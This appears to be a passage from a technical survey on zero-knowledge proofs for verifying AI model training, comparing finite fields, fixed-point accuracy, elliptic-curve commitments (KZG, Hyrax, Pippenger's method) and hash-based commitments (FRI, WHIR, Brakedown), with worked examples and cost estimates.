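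The natural remedy for a long batch is to divide the tokens into blocks of 65,536, compute a separate 8-bit total for each block, rescale the totals and add them. For 4,194,304 tokens and the same layer, this produces 64 partial sums for each of 16.8 million weights, or about 1.1 billion extra values. The matrices X and dY have 34 billion entries at that batch size, so the increase is only about 3%. Solberg uses the same method in attention, with blocks of 4,096 positions. The declared training procedure has to specify the blocks in advance, because rounding each partial sum can give a slightly different gradient from rounding the total.

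Scaling factors cause a further problem specific to training. To fit activations of varying size into 8 bits, Solberg gives each row of activations and each column of weights its own power-of-two scale. In the forward pass, the scales stay constant along every sum, so the prover can add whole numbers and apply the scales afterwards. The backward pass sums along the other axes. In dW = Xᵀ·dY, each term comes from a different token, so if each token has its own scale, the terms can't be added directly as whole numbers. W and dY have the same problem, because each is also used in sums along two different axes. The trainer must either use a single scale for each tensor, which loses precision, or make a second 8-bit copy of X, W and dY with scales along the other axis. By Solberg's count, a second copy adds one committed element and two lookups per entry.

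Small fields also limit the number of lookups. A common lookup argument called LogUp adds up one fraction for each value looked up and compares the total with a matching sum over the table. If the prover looks up a value that isn't in the table p times, the p identical fractions add up to zero modulo p and don't affect the check. Solberg avoids this by dividing the lookups into chunks of at most 2³⁰. The longest Qwen2.5-32B proof, for 16,384 tokens, needed 726 chunks.

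The Goldilocks field can add billions of 16-bit products without limbs or partial sums, and no realistic proof reaches its limit on lookups. Its elements are twice as long as those of a 31-bit field, but a 16-bit number split across two elements of a 31-bit field also takes up 8 bytes. A 31-bit field is therefore the better fit if 8-bit gradients are accurate enough. Otherwise, Goldilocks is better.

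### Why challenges need an extension field

The verifier's random challenges must come from a larger field, even if the data stays in the small one. In each round of sumcheck for a matrix product, up to two of the possible challenge values let a false polynomial pass, so the chance of drawing one in a 31-bit field is at most about one in a billion. A prover that derives its own challenges by hashing can keep changing the false polynomial and hashing again until it gets one of those values. alinush measured 52.7 ns for one BLAKE3 hash of 64 bytes, so a billion hashes would take one CPU core about a minute.

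*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) gives the standard solution of drawing the challenges from an extension field. An extension field works like the complex numbers, which combine two real numbers as a + bi and set i² = −1. The degree-4 extension of KoalaBear combines four elements as a + bX + cX² + dX³ and sets X⁴ = 3. It has about 2¹²⁴ members, which makes the same attack infeasible. Over Goldilocks, degree 2 is enough to give about 2¹²⁸ members. An element of either extension takes 16 bytes.

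Drawing sumcheck's random challenges from an extension field cancels much of the small field's apparent advantage. A table of N numbers takes 4N bytes in a 31-bit field and 32N bytes in a curve field, an eightfold difference. After the first challenge, sumcheck combines the entries in pairs, which halves their number, but in the small-field table each new entry is an extension-field number four times as long. That table grows to 8N bytes, while the curve-field table shrinks to 16N. From then on the advantage is only twofold. If the prover reads every table once, it reads 20N bytes in total with the small field and 64N with the curve field, a ratio of 3.2. Solberg recovers part of the loss by having the prover return to the original numbers for the second round, so it never stores the half-size table and writes only a quarter-size one.

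Matrix products keep most of the eightfold saving in memory traffic. The prover mainly makes a single pass over each matrix, reading 4-byte entries and producing a table with only n rows. It multiplies each entry by a 16-byte coefficient, which takes four word products, far fewer than one multiplication in a curve field. Lookups lose the most of this saving, because the prover combines every looked-up value with a challenge at the start and so handles 16-byte elements from then on.

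Some steps need even larger challenges. Solberg uses a degree-8 extension for opening commitments, with 32-byte elements, as large as those of a curve field. One part of its security analysis bounds a cheater's chance of success at about 2⁻¹⁶⁴. With degree 4, the same formula would give a much weaker bound of about 2⁻⁴⁰. The complete proof reaches about 103 bits of security, so comparing its speed with that of a 128-bit prover would unfairly favor it.

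### Binary fields

In a binary field, addition is the exclusive-or of two bit strings, with no carries. A binary tower is a series of fields of 2, 4, 8 and more bits, each contained in the next, so a prover can store a one-bit value in one bit instead of a whole word. The challenges come from the large fields in the tower.

Binary fields make it much faster to commit to short values. Ulvetanna's binary prover, Binius, committed to 268 million one-bit values in 0.59 seconds, while a Goldilocks prover took 29 seconds. Binius took 5.2 seconds for 8-bit values and 59 seconds for 64-bit values, while the Goldilocks prover still took 29 seconds for each. Binary fields also suit proofs about hash functions, which consist mainly of operations on bits. In a16z crypto's *Boosting Lasso+Jolt through faster commitments*, Thaler expected an optimized binary prover to prove more than 5,000 runs of the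 Keccak hash function's core per second on one thread. A training proof could use such hash proofs to show that a batch came from a dataset with a published hash.

Binary fields are a poor fit for neural network arithmetic. In a binary field 3 + 1 is 2, because the carry disappears, and any number added to itself gives zero. The sum Σ_k X_ik·W_kj is therefore computed differently in the field than over the integers, and the sumcheck identity for matrix products no longer describes the layer. The prover could represent integer multiplication with bit operations, or look up each 8-bit product in a table of 65,536 entries. Applied directly, either approach requires separate work for each product and loses the saving from sumcheck, so prime fields are the better choice for linear layers.

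### Accuracy in fixed point

The best measurements of accuracy come from inference. Solberg compared an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the original in BF16, the 16-bit floating-point format common in training. The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. Two ordinary 8-bit versions raised perplexity by only 0.7% and 1.6%. The integer version chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Test scores fell less, from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics.

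Solberg tried greater precision in four places, and it helped in only one. Using 12-bit queries and keys removed 37% of the perplexity gap, while a floating-point softmax removed none. Much of the gap may come from the 8-bit inputs to every layer, although Solberg did not test this. Xia and colleagues cite a more encouraging result, in which 12-bit integers closely preserved the output of small language models.

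Training poses difficulties that inference does not, such as very small updates. If weights are stored in steps of 1/256, an update of 0.0001 is 0.026 of a step and rounds to zero. The same update could be applied a thousand times without changing the weight. The trainer can keep a longer copy of each weight, say 24 bits, for the update and round it to 8 bits for the matrix products. The update involves no long sums, so 24 bits fit in a 31-bit field, but the second copy adds another committed element and more range checks for every weight. These inference results do not show whether a large model trained this way would match one trained in BF16.

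### Proving the computation that the GPU ran

One can object to the mismatch between a fixed-point proof and a floating-point run even if accuracy is good. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, 2026) consider it acceptable for inference but not for training, where the aim is to show that a particular sequence of GPU operations took place.

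Rounding cannot remove the difference between a floating-point run and a fixed-point run, because floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves the total unchanged, while adding 2 at once gives 16,777,218. Over thousands of training steps, such differences can accumulate and leave the two runs with different weights.

How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the proof. If a trainer runs the declared fixed-point procedure and releases the resulting weights, the proof describes exactly how the released model was produced. If the trainer runs BF16 and later proves a fixed-point imitation of that run, the proof covers a model that nobody uses. A regulator who wants to know what a cluster of GPUs computed needs a proof of the original operations.

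Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove BF16 and 32-bit floating-point operations directly. Training would have to be reproducible bit for bit, which they say adds 1.6–8.2% to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Some ways of dividing a layer among GPUs are much harder to make reproducible. The shortcut for matrix products also doesn't work, because a sum rounded after every addition is not a sum in a finite field. Their design instead checks randomly chosen entries, each of which takes 4,096 multiplications and additions in the layer above. These checks catch widespread cheating but can miss a few altered entries. The design is a proposal, its costs are estimates, and they expect a deployable version to take about three years.

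*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) takes another approach, checking ordinary floating-point inference by recomputing sampled operations inside the proof and allowing each result a margin for rounding. Each check starts from the inputs that the GPU actually used, so errors do not build up from one operation to the next. In tests on five models, the check wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic. At the default settings, however, a provider can do almost half of the work incorrectly, measured by compute, and still pass. In training, a trainer might exploit even correct margins by pushing the rounding in the same direction at every step, slowly steering the weights.

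*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) replaces the finite field with rounded complex numbers, which both the prover and the verifier use in their calculations. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose answer is within Δ₀ of the exact result, and very probably rejects any answer further away than a larger distance Δ. The guarantee is relative to the exact mathematical result, not to a particular method of rounding.

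Rounding makes cheating harder to detect. Over a finite field, a false polynomial differs from the true one at almost every point, and the verifier rejects any difference. Over the complex numbers, the difference can be tiny at many points, and a dishonest prover can shrink its error a little in each round until it looks like rounding error. Das and colleagues prevent this by keeping every evaluation point on the unit circle, where they can bound how often the difference becomes small. They then work backward from the input to set a tolerance for each layer.

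The result is theoretical so far, and its bounds are far from practical for training. Δ₀ must be smaller than Δ by a number of bits that grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the computation. For a depth of 1,000 and 2⁴⁰ operations, the formula without its constant factor gives several hundred thousand bits. A better analysis might reduce this upper bound on the precision needed, but BF16 numbers have only 16 bits in total. The prover's work also grows with the number of individual additions and multiplications, so the general protocol lacks the n² shortcut for matrix products. For now, a trainer who wants that shortcut has to train in whole numbers or prove a whole-number copy of the run.

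## Committing with elliptic curves

Once the trainer has expressed a step in whole numbers, the prover has to commit to them. A curve-based system does this with a multi-scalar multiplication (MSM), which multiplies each entry of a tensor by its own fixed curve point and adds the results. Adding two points on an elliptic curve gives a third, and multiplying a point by 5 means adding five copies of it. On the curve BLS12-381, the multipliers have up to 255 bits and the coordinates of the points have up to 381. One point addition takes around a dozen multiplications of these longer numbers, so the number of point additions is a good measure of the prover's work.

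### KZG

KZG, named after its inventors Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, commits to a polynomial in one variable. zkSecurity's *Variants of KZG* divides the scheme into three parts:

1. **Setup.** The setup participants choose a secret number α, publish the points G, αG, α²G and so on up to αᵈ⁻¹G, and destroy α.
2. **Commit.** For a polynomial f(X) = f₀ + f₁X + f₂X² + …, the prover computes f₀·G + f₁·αG + f₂·α²G + …, which equals f(α)·G. This is an MSM with one term per coefficient, and the result is a single point.
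3. **Open.** To show that f(u) = v, the prover divides f(X) − v by X − u. The division leaves no remainder exactly when f(u) = v. The prover then commits to the quotient q(X), which takes a second MSM of almost the same length.

The verifier checks that q(α)·(α − u) = f(α) − v without knowing α. It uses a pairing, an operation that can multiply two numbers hidden inside curve points.

The numbers in the second MSM are much larger than those in the first. For example, f(X) = X³ + 2X + 1 has small coefficients, but its quotient at u is X² + uX + (u² + 2). In a real proof u is a random number of about 255 bits, so two of the three coefficients are also that long.

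A tensor corresponds to a polynomial in many variables, so KZG has to be adapted. *Variants of KZG* (Thakore, 2026) compares two adaptations, PST and Zeromorph. PST uses one secret per variable and a special setup that includes products of the secrets. Zeromorph rewrites a claim about the many-variable polynomial as one about polynomials in a single variable, so an ordinary KZG setup is enough. With either scheme, the prover can commit to a tensor of N entries with an MSM of length N, using the entries as multipliers.

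### Hyrax

Wahby, Tzialla and colleagues introduced Hyrax, whose setup involves no secret, in *Doubly-efficient zkSNARKs without trusted setup* (2018). Hyrax arranges the tensor as a matrix M. A tensor with 2²⁴ entries, or about 16.8 million, fills a square matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The setup then consists of 4,096 curve points, P₁ to P₄₀₉₆, which anyone can derive by hashing a public text.

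The prover commits to each row separately:

C_i = Σ_j M_ij·P_j.

The commitment is the list of all 4,096 row commitments, so the prover computes 4,096 short MSMs instead of the single long one in KZG. To hide the entries as well as fix them, the prover adds a random multiple of one more curve point to each row commitment.

To open the tensor at the point (u, v), the prover combines its rows into a single row t, using the weights eq(u, i) from the matrix sumcheck, and sends t to the verifier. The entries of t are t_j = Σ_i eq(u, i)·M_ij. The verifier combines the row commitments C_i with the same weights and checks that the result matches a commitment to t, so that Σ_i eq(u, i)·C_i = Σ_j t_j·P_j. It then checks that Σ_j t_j·eq(v, j) equals the claimed value.

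Sending t would reveal information about the tensor, so practical versions prove the same two facts without sending it. Worldcoin's *Hyrax Polynomial Commitment Scheme* explains that this proof works on vectors the length of a row rather than the whole tensor. Combining the rows takes about 17 million field multiplications, but the MSMs in the opening involve only a few thousand points each. However, the commitment is 4,096 points instead of one, and the verifier has to compute an MSM over all of them.

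### Pippenger's bucket method

The simplest way to multiply a point by a long number is to double once per bit and add wherever the bit is 1. *SRE* (Ku, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of λ doublings and λ/2 additions for a λ-bit number. For 2²⁴ numbers of 255 bits, that is about 6.4 billion operations.

Pippenger's bucket method saves most of them by adding points together before multiplying. It can be followed in decimal with the sum 23P + 41Q + 21R + 43S:

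1. Split every multiplier into short pieces, called windows. Here the windows are the tens digit and the units digit.
2. In each window, put every point in the bucket numbered with its digit, then add up the points in each bucket. In the tens window, bucket 2 contains P + R and bucket 4 contains Q + S. In the units window, bucket 1 contains Q + R and bucket 3 contains P + S.
3. Multiply each bucket's total by the bucket's number, and add up the results. The prover can do this with additions alone. It goes from the highest bucket to the lowest, keeping a running total of the buckets so far, and adds up the running totals. In the tens window, these are B₄, B₄, B₄ + B₂ and B₄ + B₂, which add up to 4B₄ + 2B₂.
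4. Multiply the result for the tens by ten, and add the result for the units.

In practice, the windows are groups of c bits, so step 4 needs only c doublings per window.

The first point in a bucket needs no addition, so Luo and Gong count n − (2ᶜ − 1) additions to fill the buckets with n points. The running totals take about two additions per bucket, or 2 × 2ᶜ in total. Each window therefore needs about n + 2ᶜ additions, which matches the figure in the notes *Multi Scalar Multiplication*.

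### A tensor of 2²⁴ entries

A 255-bit number fills 13 windows of 20 bits. Each window has about a million buckets, so a full-size MSM over 2²⁴ points takes

13 × (2²⁴ + 2²⁰) ≈ 232 million point additions,

about 28 times fewer than the simple method. Longer windows reduce the number of passes over the points but add buckets. With 16-bit windows the count rises to 270 million, and with 24-bit windows to 369 million.

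If every entry has only 8 bits, a single window with 256 buckets is enough, and the total falls to about 17 million additions, or one per entry. Zero entries need no addition. A negative entry such as −3 becomes a full-size number in the field, so the prover should instead multiply the point by 3 and subtract the result. This takes almost no extra work because negating a point only changes the sign of one coordinate.

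In Hyrax, every row has its own buckets, so the best windows are shorter and long entries need more additions. The table uses the best window length in each case:

| Size of each entry | KZG, one MSM of 2²⁴ | Hyrax, 4,096 MSMs of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 17 million | 18 million |
| 16 bits | 17 million | 36 million |
| 24 bits | 34 million | 53 million |
| 255 bits | 232 million | 545 million |

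Negating a curve point takes little computation, so digits can run from −2ᶜ⁻¹ to 2ᶜ⁻¹, which halves the number of buckets and reduces the full-size KZG figure to 225 million. Ku and colleagues found that they could remove 25% of the operations by looking for pairs of multipliers that have the same digits in several windows and adding their points in advance. That gain depends on short windows, and they treat 4 to 8 bits as typical. With 20-bit windows, only about 10,000 pairs among 2²⁴ random multipliers would be expected to match in even two windows, too few to matter.

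### Why the saving from small entries disappears

The witness consists mostly of small numbers, so a curve-based commitment to it needs only about one or two additions per entry. But the rest of the proof can require commitments to full-size numbers. a16z crypto's *A technical FAQ on Lasso, Jolt, and recent advancements in SNARK design* describes curve-based commitments as very slow for random field elements, though faster than hash-based ones for small values until provers over binary fields arrived.

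Lookup arguments are the largest source of full-size numbers. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) uses a lookup argument of the same kind as LogUp, in which each looked-up value s contributes the inverse 1/(β + s), where β is a random challenge. The prover commits to the looked-up values and then to their inverses. Even when s is small, its inverse is usually full-size. For example, modulo 101 with β = 40, the values 1, 2 and 3 give the inverses 69, 89 and 47. For 2²⁴ lookups of 8-bit values, committing to the values therefore takes about 17 million point additions, and committing to the inverses takes about 232 million.

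For softmax, Sun and colleagues split each attention score into five pieces and look up every piece, so each score produces at least five inverses. At 13 or more point additions per inverse, that is at least 65 point additions per score.

KZG openings are another source of full-size scalars, because the quotient contains powers of the random point u. KZG commitments are homomorphic, meaning that the commitment to f + g is the sum of the commitments to f and g. The prover can therefore batch many tensors into one random linear combination and open it with one full-size MSM instead of one per tensor.

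A rough count for the linear layer described earlier, with 2,048 tokens and a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, shows how these parts compare. It assumes KZG, entries of at most 16 bits, inverses committed as in zkLLM, and two lookups for each rescaled entry of Y, dX and dW:

| What the prover commits to | Amount | Point additions |
|---|---|---|
| The seven matrices of the step | 84 million small numbers | 84 million |
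| Remainders from rescaling | 34 million small numbers | 34 million |
| Inverses for the lookups | 67 million full-size numbers | 927 million |
| Quotient for one combined opening | 17 million full-size numbers | 232 million |

Full-size numbers account for about 90% of the additions. The estimate leaves out activation functions and the rounding of the weight update, both of which add lookups. The number of additions depends heavily on the choice of lookup argument. According to a16z crypto, Lasso avoids commitments to random field elements. Replacing the inverses with small numbers would remove most of the work in the third row, although the openings would still need full-size values.

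Batching has also become faster for the verifier. To combine n commitments safely, the verifier normally multiplies each one by a random λ-bit weight, so that an error cancels out with probability at most 2^(−λ). Gabizon and Krachun (2026), in *Pushing the boundaries of group-based aggregation with zero-evading generators*, state that this takes on the order of λn/log n additions with Pippenger's method, and they construct weights that need only O(n + λ). For 1,000 commitments and λ = 128, ignoring constant factors, that is about 1,100 additions instead of 13,000. This hardly changes the prover's total work, because producing each commitment still requires an MSM over 2²⁴ entries.

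### Memory for the setup points

A KZG prover needs one setup point for every entry of the largest tensor it commits to at once. A compressed BLS12-381 point takes 48 bytes, the size Autonomys Network's *KZG Polynomial Commitments* (2022) gives for a KZG proof, which is a single point. The points for a tensor of 2²⁴ entries therefore take about 0.8 GB. Compression omits one of each point's two coordinates, which the prover must restore before adding points, and this doubles the total to 1.6 GB. Hyrax needs 4,096 setup points for the same tensor, or about 0.2 MB compressed.

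| For 2²⁴ entries on BLS12-381 | KZG | Hyrax |
|---|---|---|
| Setup points, compressed | 0.8 GB | 0.2 MB |
| Commitment | 48 bytes | 0.2 MB |
| Secret to destroy after setup | yes | no |

The multipliers and buckets also take up memory. Full-size multipliers for 2²⁴ entries occupy 0.5 GB, compared with 17 MB for 8-bit ones. A bucket typically holds three coordinates, or 144 bytes, so a GPU that processes all 13 windows at once needs about 2 GB for buckets. Noël and Plantard (2026) note that many studies report memory as the main obstacle to larger MSMs. Their method adapts the number of buckets to the memory available, which makes it more efficient on small devices.

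The prover can also use more memory to save time. Because the setup points never change, it can store multiples of each one and let all windows share a single set of buckets. The basic form of this method in *Speeding Up Multi-Scalar Multiplication over Fixed Points* takes nh + q/2 additions for n points, where q is the number of possible digits and h is the number of windows. For a full-size KZG commitment with 24-bit windows, this gives about 193 million additions, 14% fewer than with signed digits alone, but the prover has to store 11 times as many points. The tradeoff is much better for Hyrax. With 13-bit windows, the total falls from 545 million additions to about 352 million, and the stored multiples take up only 4 MB.

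### MSM on a GPU

The bucket method divides well among a GPU's thousands of threads. As *ZKProphet* describes, programs usually assign one thread to each bucket and can process the windows independently. Only the last step, which combines the windows, has to run sequentially, and many programs leave it to the CPU.

Xia and colleagues found that arithmetic, not memory bandwidth, limits the speed of an MSM on an A100 GPU. The main parts of the computation used only 15–23% of the bandwidth that a plain copy achieves, and spent much of their time waiting for one large-integer operation to finish before the next could start. A curve-based commitment would therefore gain little from faster memory and more from faster integer arithmetic. Faster memory would, however, help the encoding step of a hash-based commitment to the same tensor.

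The bucket method is not always the fastest, because the work on the buckets does not shrink with the number of points. For an MSM of 4,096 full-size terms, 20-bit windows would need 13.7 million additions, compared with 1.6 million operations for simple doubling and adding. Shorter windows solve this problem in theory, but they leave fewer buckets to divide among the threads.

Xia and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they added Pippenger's method to zkLLM's openings. The three large openings took about 2.3 seconds with or without it, while the three small ones slowed by 33%, from 1.27 to 1.69 seconds. Their first version, with 8,192 groups of buckets per window, left much of the GPU idle. Reducing the number to 1,024 recovered most of the loss. They conclude that the amount of parallel work within each window decides whether an MSM program helps. Counts of point additions therefore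 predict the speed of long MSMs well but can mislead for the short ones that Hyrax uses.

### Reusing commitments to fixed weights

In inference, the weights don't change between requests, so one commitment can serve every proof. On an A100, Sun and colleagues needed 531 seconds to commit to the weights of LLaMA-2-7B and 986 seconds for LLaMA-2-13B. Proving one forward pass took 620 and 803 seconds, respectively. If the prover had to repeat the commitment for each proof, the total time would roughly double. Spread over 1,000 proofs, a single commitment adds less than one second to each.

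LoRA fine-tuning benefits in the same way for its frozen matrices. The prover still has to open the commitment at every step, because each step uses the frozen weights at new random points. These openings took a substantial share of the time in VeriLoRA. Xia and colleagues suggest merging them into fewer, larger openings, which would also suit the bucket method better.

Full training loses the benefit, because W′ and dW, each as large as W, are new at every step. At the rate Sun and colleagues measured, about 13 million weights per second, committing to two tensors the size of a 7-billion-parameter model would take almost 18 minutes per step, not counting the rest of the proof. zkLLM dates from 2024, and a better MSM could reduce this time considerably, but the prover would still have to commit to both tensors at every step.

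Because elliptic-curve commitments are homomorphic, the prover doesn't have to commit to the updated weights from scratch. If U is the rounded update and W′ = W − U, the prover can subtract the commitment to U from the commitment to W to get the commitment to W′. This takes one point subtraction per tensor with KZG and one per row with Hyrax. The prover still has to commit to U, but its entries are short, and those that round to zero require no additions. The saving is therefore largest with coarse weights and a small learning rate, but under these conditions rounding can also stop the model from learning. Hash roots can't be subtracted like this, so a hash-based prover that needs a new root for W′ has to encode and hash all the weights again.

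## Committing with hashes over small fields

To make a hash-based commitment, the prover encodes the tensor with an error-correcting code and hashes the result to a 32-byte root. This requires no MSM. The prover later proves an evaluation by revealing a few randomly chosen pieces of the encoded data.

### A four-entry example

The table used earlier to explain polynomial commitments, with entries 3, 5, 2 and 7, is large enough to show the whole procedure. All arithmetic is modulo 101.

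1. The prover arranges the entries as a matrix with rows (3, 5) and (2, 7).
2. It reads each row as the coefficients of a polynomial, here 3 + 5X and 2 + 7X, and evaluates it at more points than the row has entries. At the points 1, 10, −1 and −10, the rows become (8, 53, 99, 54) and (9, 72, 96, 33).
3. It hashes each column of the encoded matrix. The first hash covers the pair (8, 9).
4. It hashes these results in pairs, and the new hashes in pairs, until only the root is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and its root is the commitment.

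Step 2 uses a Reed–Solomon code with a rate of 1/2, which is the original length, 2, divided by the encoded length, 4. Two different polynomials of degree one agree at no more than one point, so the encodings of two different rows differ in at least three of the four positions. With rows of 4,096 entries and the same rate, the encodings of two different rows differ in more than half of the 8,192 positions.

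Suppose the verifier asks for the value at the point (4, 2), which is 27. The prover combines the rows with the weights −3 and 4, as in Hyrax, and sends the combined row (−1, 13). The verifier applies the column weights −1 and 2 and gets 1 + 26 = 27. It then encodes (−1, 13) itself, which gives (12, 28, 87, 71), and asks for some random columns. For the column (53, 72), it computes −3·53 + 4·72 = 129, or 28 modulo 101, which matches the second entry of the encoded row. The prover also sends the neighbouring hashes on the way up to the root, so the verifier can confirm that the column belongs to the commitment.

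A prover who sent (0, 13) to support a false value of 26 would fail at every column, because that row encodes to (13, 29, 88, 72). Any false row can match in at most one of the four columns, so each random query exposes it with probability at least 3/4.

A dishonest prover could also have committed to rows that are not valid encodings. The verifier therefore asks for another combination of the rows, with random weights, and checks it the same way. This test can show only that each row is close to a valid encoding. The amount of error the test can safely tolerate determines how many queries the verifier needs.

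### Folding: FRI, STIR, WHIR and BaseFold

FRI, the test that most STARKs use, shortens one long polynomial by folding it. The values at x and −x give the polynomial's even and odd parts. For example, 3 + 5X has the values 8 and 99 at 1 and −1, modulo 101, so the parts are (8 + 99)/2 = 3 and (8 − 99)/2 = 5. The prover replaces the pair with 3 + 5r for a random challenge r, which is 23 when r = 4. The values at 10 and −10 also fold to 23, so folding reduces four values to two and a polynomial of degree one to a constant.

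If the prover had changed 53 to 54, the second pair would have folded to 54 instead of 23, and the result would not have been constant. In a real proof, the prover hashes each folded vector into a new tree and repeats the procedure until the polynomial is short enough to send. The verifier follows randomly chosen positions through all the rounds.

STIR and WHIR start from the same commitment. After each fold, they evaluate the shorter polynomial at more points than FRI would, so the rate falls from round to round and the later rounds need fewer queries. The prover computes additional transforms, but on data already shortened by folding. At 128-bit security, WHIR's proofs are about 1.95 times smaller than those of older FRI-style schemes, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*.

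FRI handles polynomials in one variable, and the known ways to adapt it to tensors increase prover time, proof size or both. BaseFold needs no such adaptation because it runs sumcheck alongside the folding, with the same random challenges. It also works with other codes. a16z crypto notes that BaseFold's proofs are larger than FRI's and its prover is slower than Brakedown's. WHIR also accepts tensors directly.

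### Codes with linear-time encoding

Reed–Solomon encoding takes time proportional to N log N for N entries. Brakedown follows the matrix procedure of the four-entry example, but uses a code whose encoding time is proportional to N. *Accelerating Hash-Based Polynomial Commitment Schemes with Linear Prover Time* (Hirner, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) describes the encoding. A sparse random graph links each entry of a row to a few entries of a shorter row, and each entry of the shorter row is a weighted sum of the entries linked to it. The prover encodes the shorter row by the same method, then uses another graph to produce the remaining check values.

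The drawback is that two encodings may differ in only about 5% of their positions. Each query then adds at most about 0.07 bits of security, so 128 bits would take at least about 1,700 queries, each returning a whole column. Orion uses nearly the same commitment but keeps the proof short. Its prover carries out the verifier's checks and uses another proof system, Virgo, to show that it did so correctly.

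Binius and Blaze are designed for binary fields. Blaze encodes data by repeating every entry several times, shuffling the copies, replacing each with the running total, and then shuffling and totaling again. Nomos, a blockchain project, explains that this takes little more than exclusive-or operations. In a binary field, for example, the running totals of 1, 1, 0, 1 are 1, 0, 0, 1. The encoding is very fast, but binary fields are still poorly suited to matrix products.

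| Scheme | Encoding work for N entries | Main work to open |
|---|---|---|
| FRI | N log N | fold and hash ever shorter vectors |
| STIR, WHIR | N log N | the same, plus encoding the shorter polynomials again |
| BaseFold | N log N | fold and hash, with sumcheck alongside |
| Brakedown | N | one pass to combine the rows |
| Orion | N | one pass, plus a Virgo proof of the checks |
| Binius | N log N, on packed bits | one pass in its original form |
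| Blaze | N, exclusive-or only | one pass, sumcheck and a small BaseFold proof |

The middle column is a poor guide to actual speed. *Shred-to-Shine Metamorphosis of (Distributed) Polynomial Commitments* (2026) presents PIPFRI, a Reed–Solomon scheme that proves 3.5 times faster than the linear-time Orion and 10 times faster than DeepFold, an earlier Reed–Solomon scheme. *TensorSwitch* (Bünz, Fenzi and colleagues, 2025) also aims to reduce both prover time and proof size. *SwitchFold* (Cong, Yuen and Yiu, 2026) targets large prime fields and lets the prover choose the fastest code for its field. Such a scheme could give a trainer quantum safety without the overflow problems of a 31-bit field, though its field elements would be longer.

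### The work for 2²⁴ entries

A tensor of 2²⁴ entries over Mersenne31 takes up 64 MiB. At rate 1/2, the encoded version has 2²⁵ elements and takes up 128 MiB.

The prover computes the encoding with a number-theoretic transform, the finite-field version of the fast Fourier transform. Fast transforms need a set of evaluation points that can be halved repeatedly. Mersenne31's nonzero elements do not contain a large set of this kind, so provers use the 2³¹ points on the circle x² + y² = 1. A transform of length 2²⁵ has 25 levels of 2²⁴ steps each, or about 419 million steps. Each step takes one multiplication and two additions. With the matrix layout, the prover encodes 4,096 rows of 4,096 entries. Each row's transform has fewer levels, so the total falls to 218 million steps.

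Suppose a FRI or WHIR prover puts 16 neighbouring elements, or 64 bytes, in each leaf of the tree. It hashes 128 MiB to produce about 2.1 million leaves and another 128 MiB to combine them, for a total of about 4.2 million hashes and 256 MiB. The matrix layout has only 8,192 leaves, so combining them adds just 0.5 MiB.

As in sumcheck, the first folding challenge turns 4-byte elements into 16-byte ones, so the first folded vector is half as long as the encoded tensor but takes up twice as much space, 256 MiB. A prover that committed after every halving would hash another 512 MiB. If it instead folds 16 elements into one before each new commitment, it hashes only about 34 MiB more, but each query has to reveal 16 elements instead of two.

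The GPU measurements by Xia and colleagues allow a rough comparison with the MSM. Their A100 copied data at 1.36 TB/s and ran Reed–Solomon encoding at about three quarters of that rate. If the transform needs three passes over memory, it takes about 0.8 ms. BLAKE3 hashing used 12% of the copy bandwidth, so the 4.2 million hashes take about 2.5 ms. The MSM estimate uses the earlier figures of a dozen multiplications per point addition and 12 billion large-field multiplications per second.

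| For 2²⁴ entries on an A100 (estimates) | KZG | Hashes over Mersenne31 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries of up to 16 bits | 17 million point additions, 17 ms | 419 million transform steps and 4.2 million hashes, 3 ms |
| Values that depend on a random challenge | 232 million point additions, 230 ms | the same steps on 16-byte elements, 8 ms |

These figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The 12 billion multiplications were on 254-bit numbers, while BLS12-381 needs longer ones. Real programs can also be much slower than estimated. Committing to 2²⁴ entries would take 1.3 seconds at the rate measured for zkLLM's weight commitments.

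The difference between the rows is more reliable than the absolute times. An MSM avoids most of its work when entries are short, but a 31-bit hash-based prover handles an 8-bit entry no faster than a 31-bit one. The hash-based prover's advantage is therefore modest for weights and activations and much larger for the inverses that some lookup arguments need. For the linear layer in the earlier KZG count, the same assumptions give about 1.3 seconds of curve work and 0.06 seconds of encoding and hashing, excluding any hash-based opening.

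However, the hash-based prover needs memory for the encoded data, about 3.1 GB for that layer at rate 1/2, mostly for the inverses. In full training of a 7-billion-parameter model, the new tensors W′ and dW have a total of 14 billion entries. Encoding and hashing them would take about 3 seconds by the same estimate, but the encodings would fill 112 GB, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold. The prover would have to process the tensors one at a time and either move the encodings to the host machine or recompute them for the queries.

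One opening can still serve many tensors. Although root hashes cannot be added, encodings of the same length can, so the prover opens a random combination of the encodings and the verifier combines the revealed elements itself. The prover can also skip the commitment to W′ = W − U, because the verifier can compute any queried element of W′ from those of W and the rounded update U. Skipping commitments this way only works for a short run of steps, because each step adds another tree that every query must open.

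Benchmarks from Starknet (2025) suggest how much small field elements help complete hash-based provers. Starknet's older prover, Stone, works over a 252-bit field, and its newer one, Stwo, works over Mersenne31. For a program that computes 65,536 Fibonacci steps on a 24-core server, Stone took 95.5 seconds and 118.5 GB of memory, while Stwo took 11.4 seconds and 11.5 GB. Stwo's proof was six times as large, at 784 kB. The provers differ in much more than the field, so smaller elements cannot account for all of the improvement.

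### What limits encoding and hashing

Encoding depends on memory and hashing on processing, so the two steps benefit from different hardware. On the A100, Xia and colleagues found that Reed–Solomon encoding nearly reached the memory bandwidth limit. This depends heavily on how the data is arranged, and a general-purpose transform library on the same card reached only 26–39% of the copy bandwidth. Hashing was limited by the rate at which the GPU issues instructions. Poseidon2, a hash function built from field multiplications, kept the integer units 63% busy, while load instructions limited BLAKE3.

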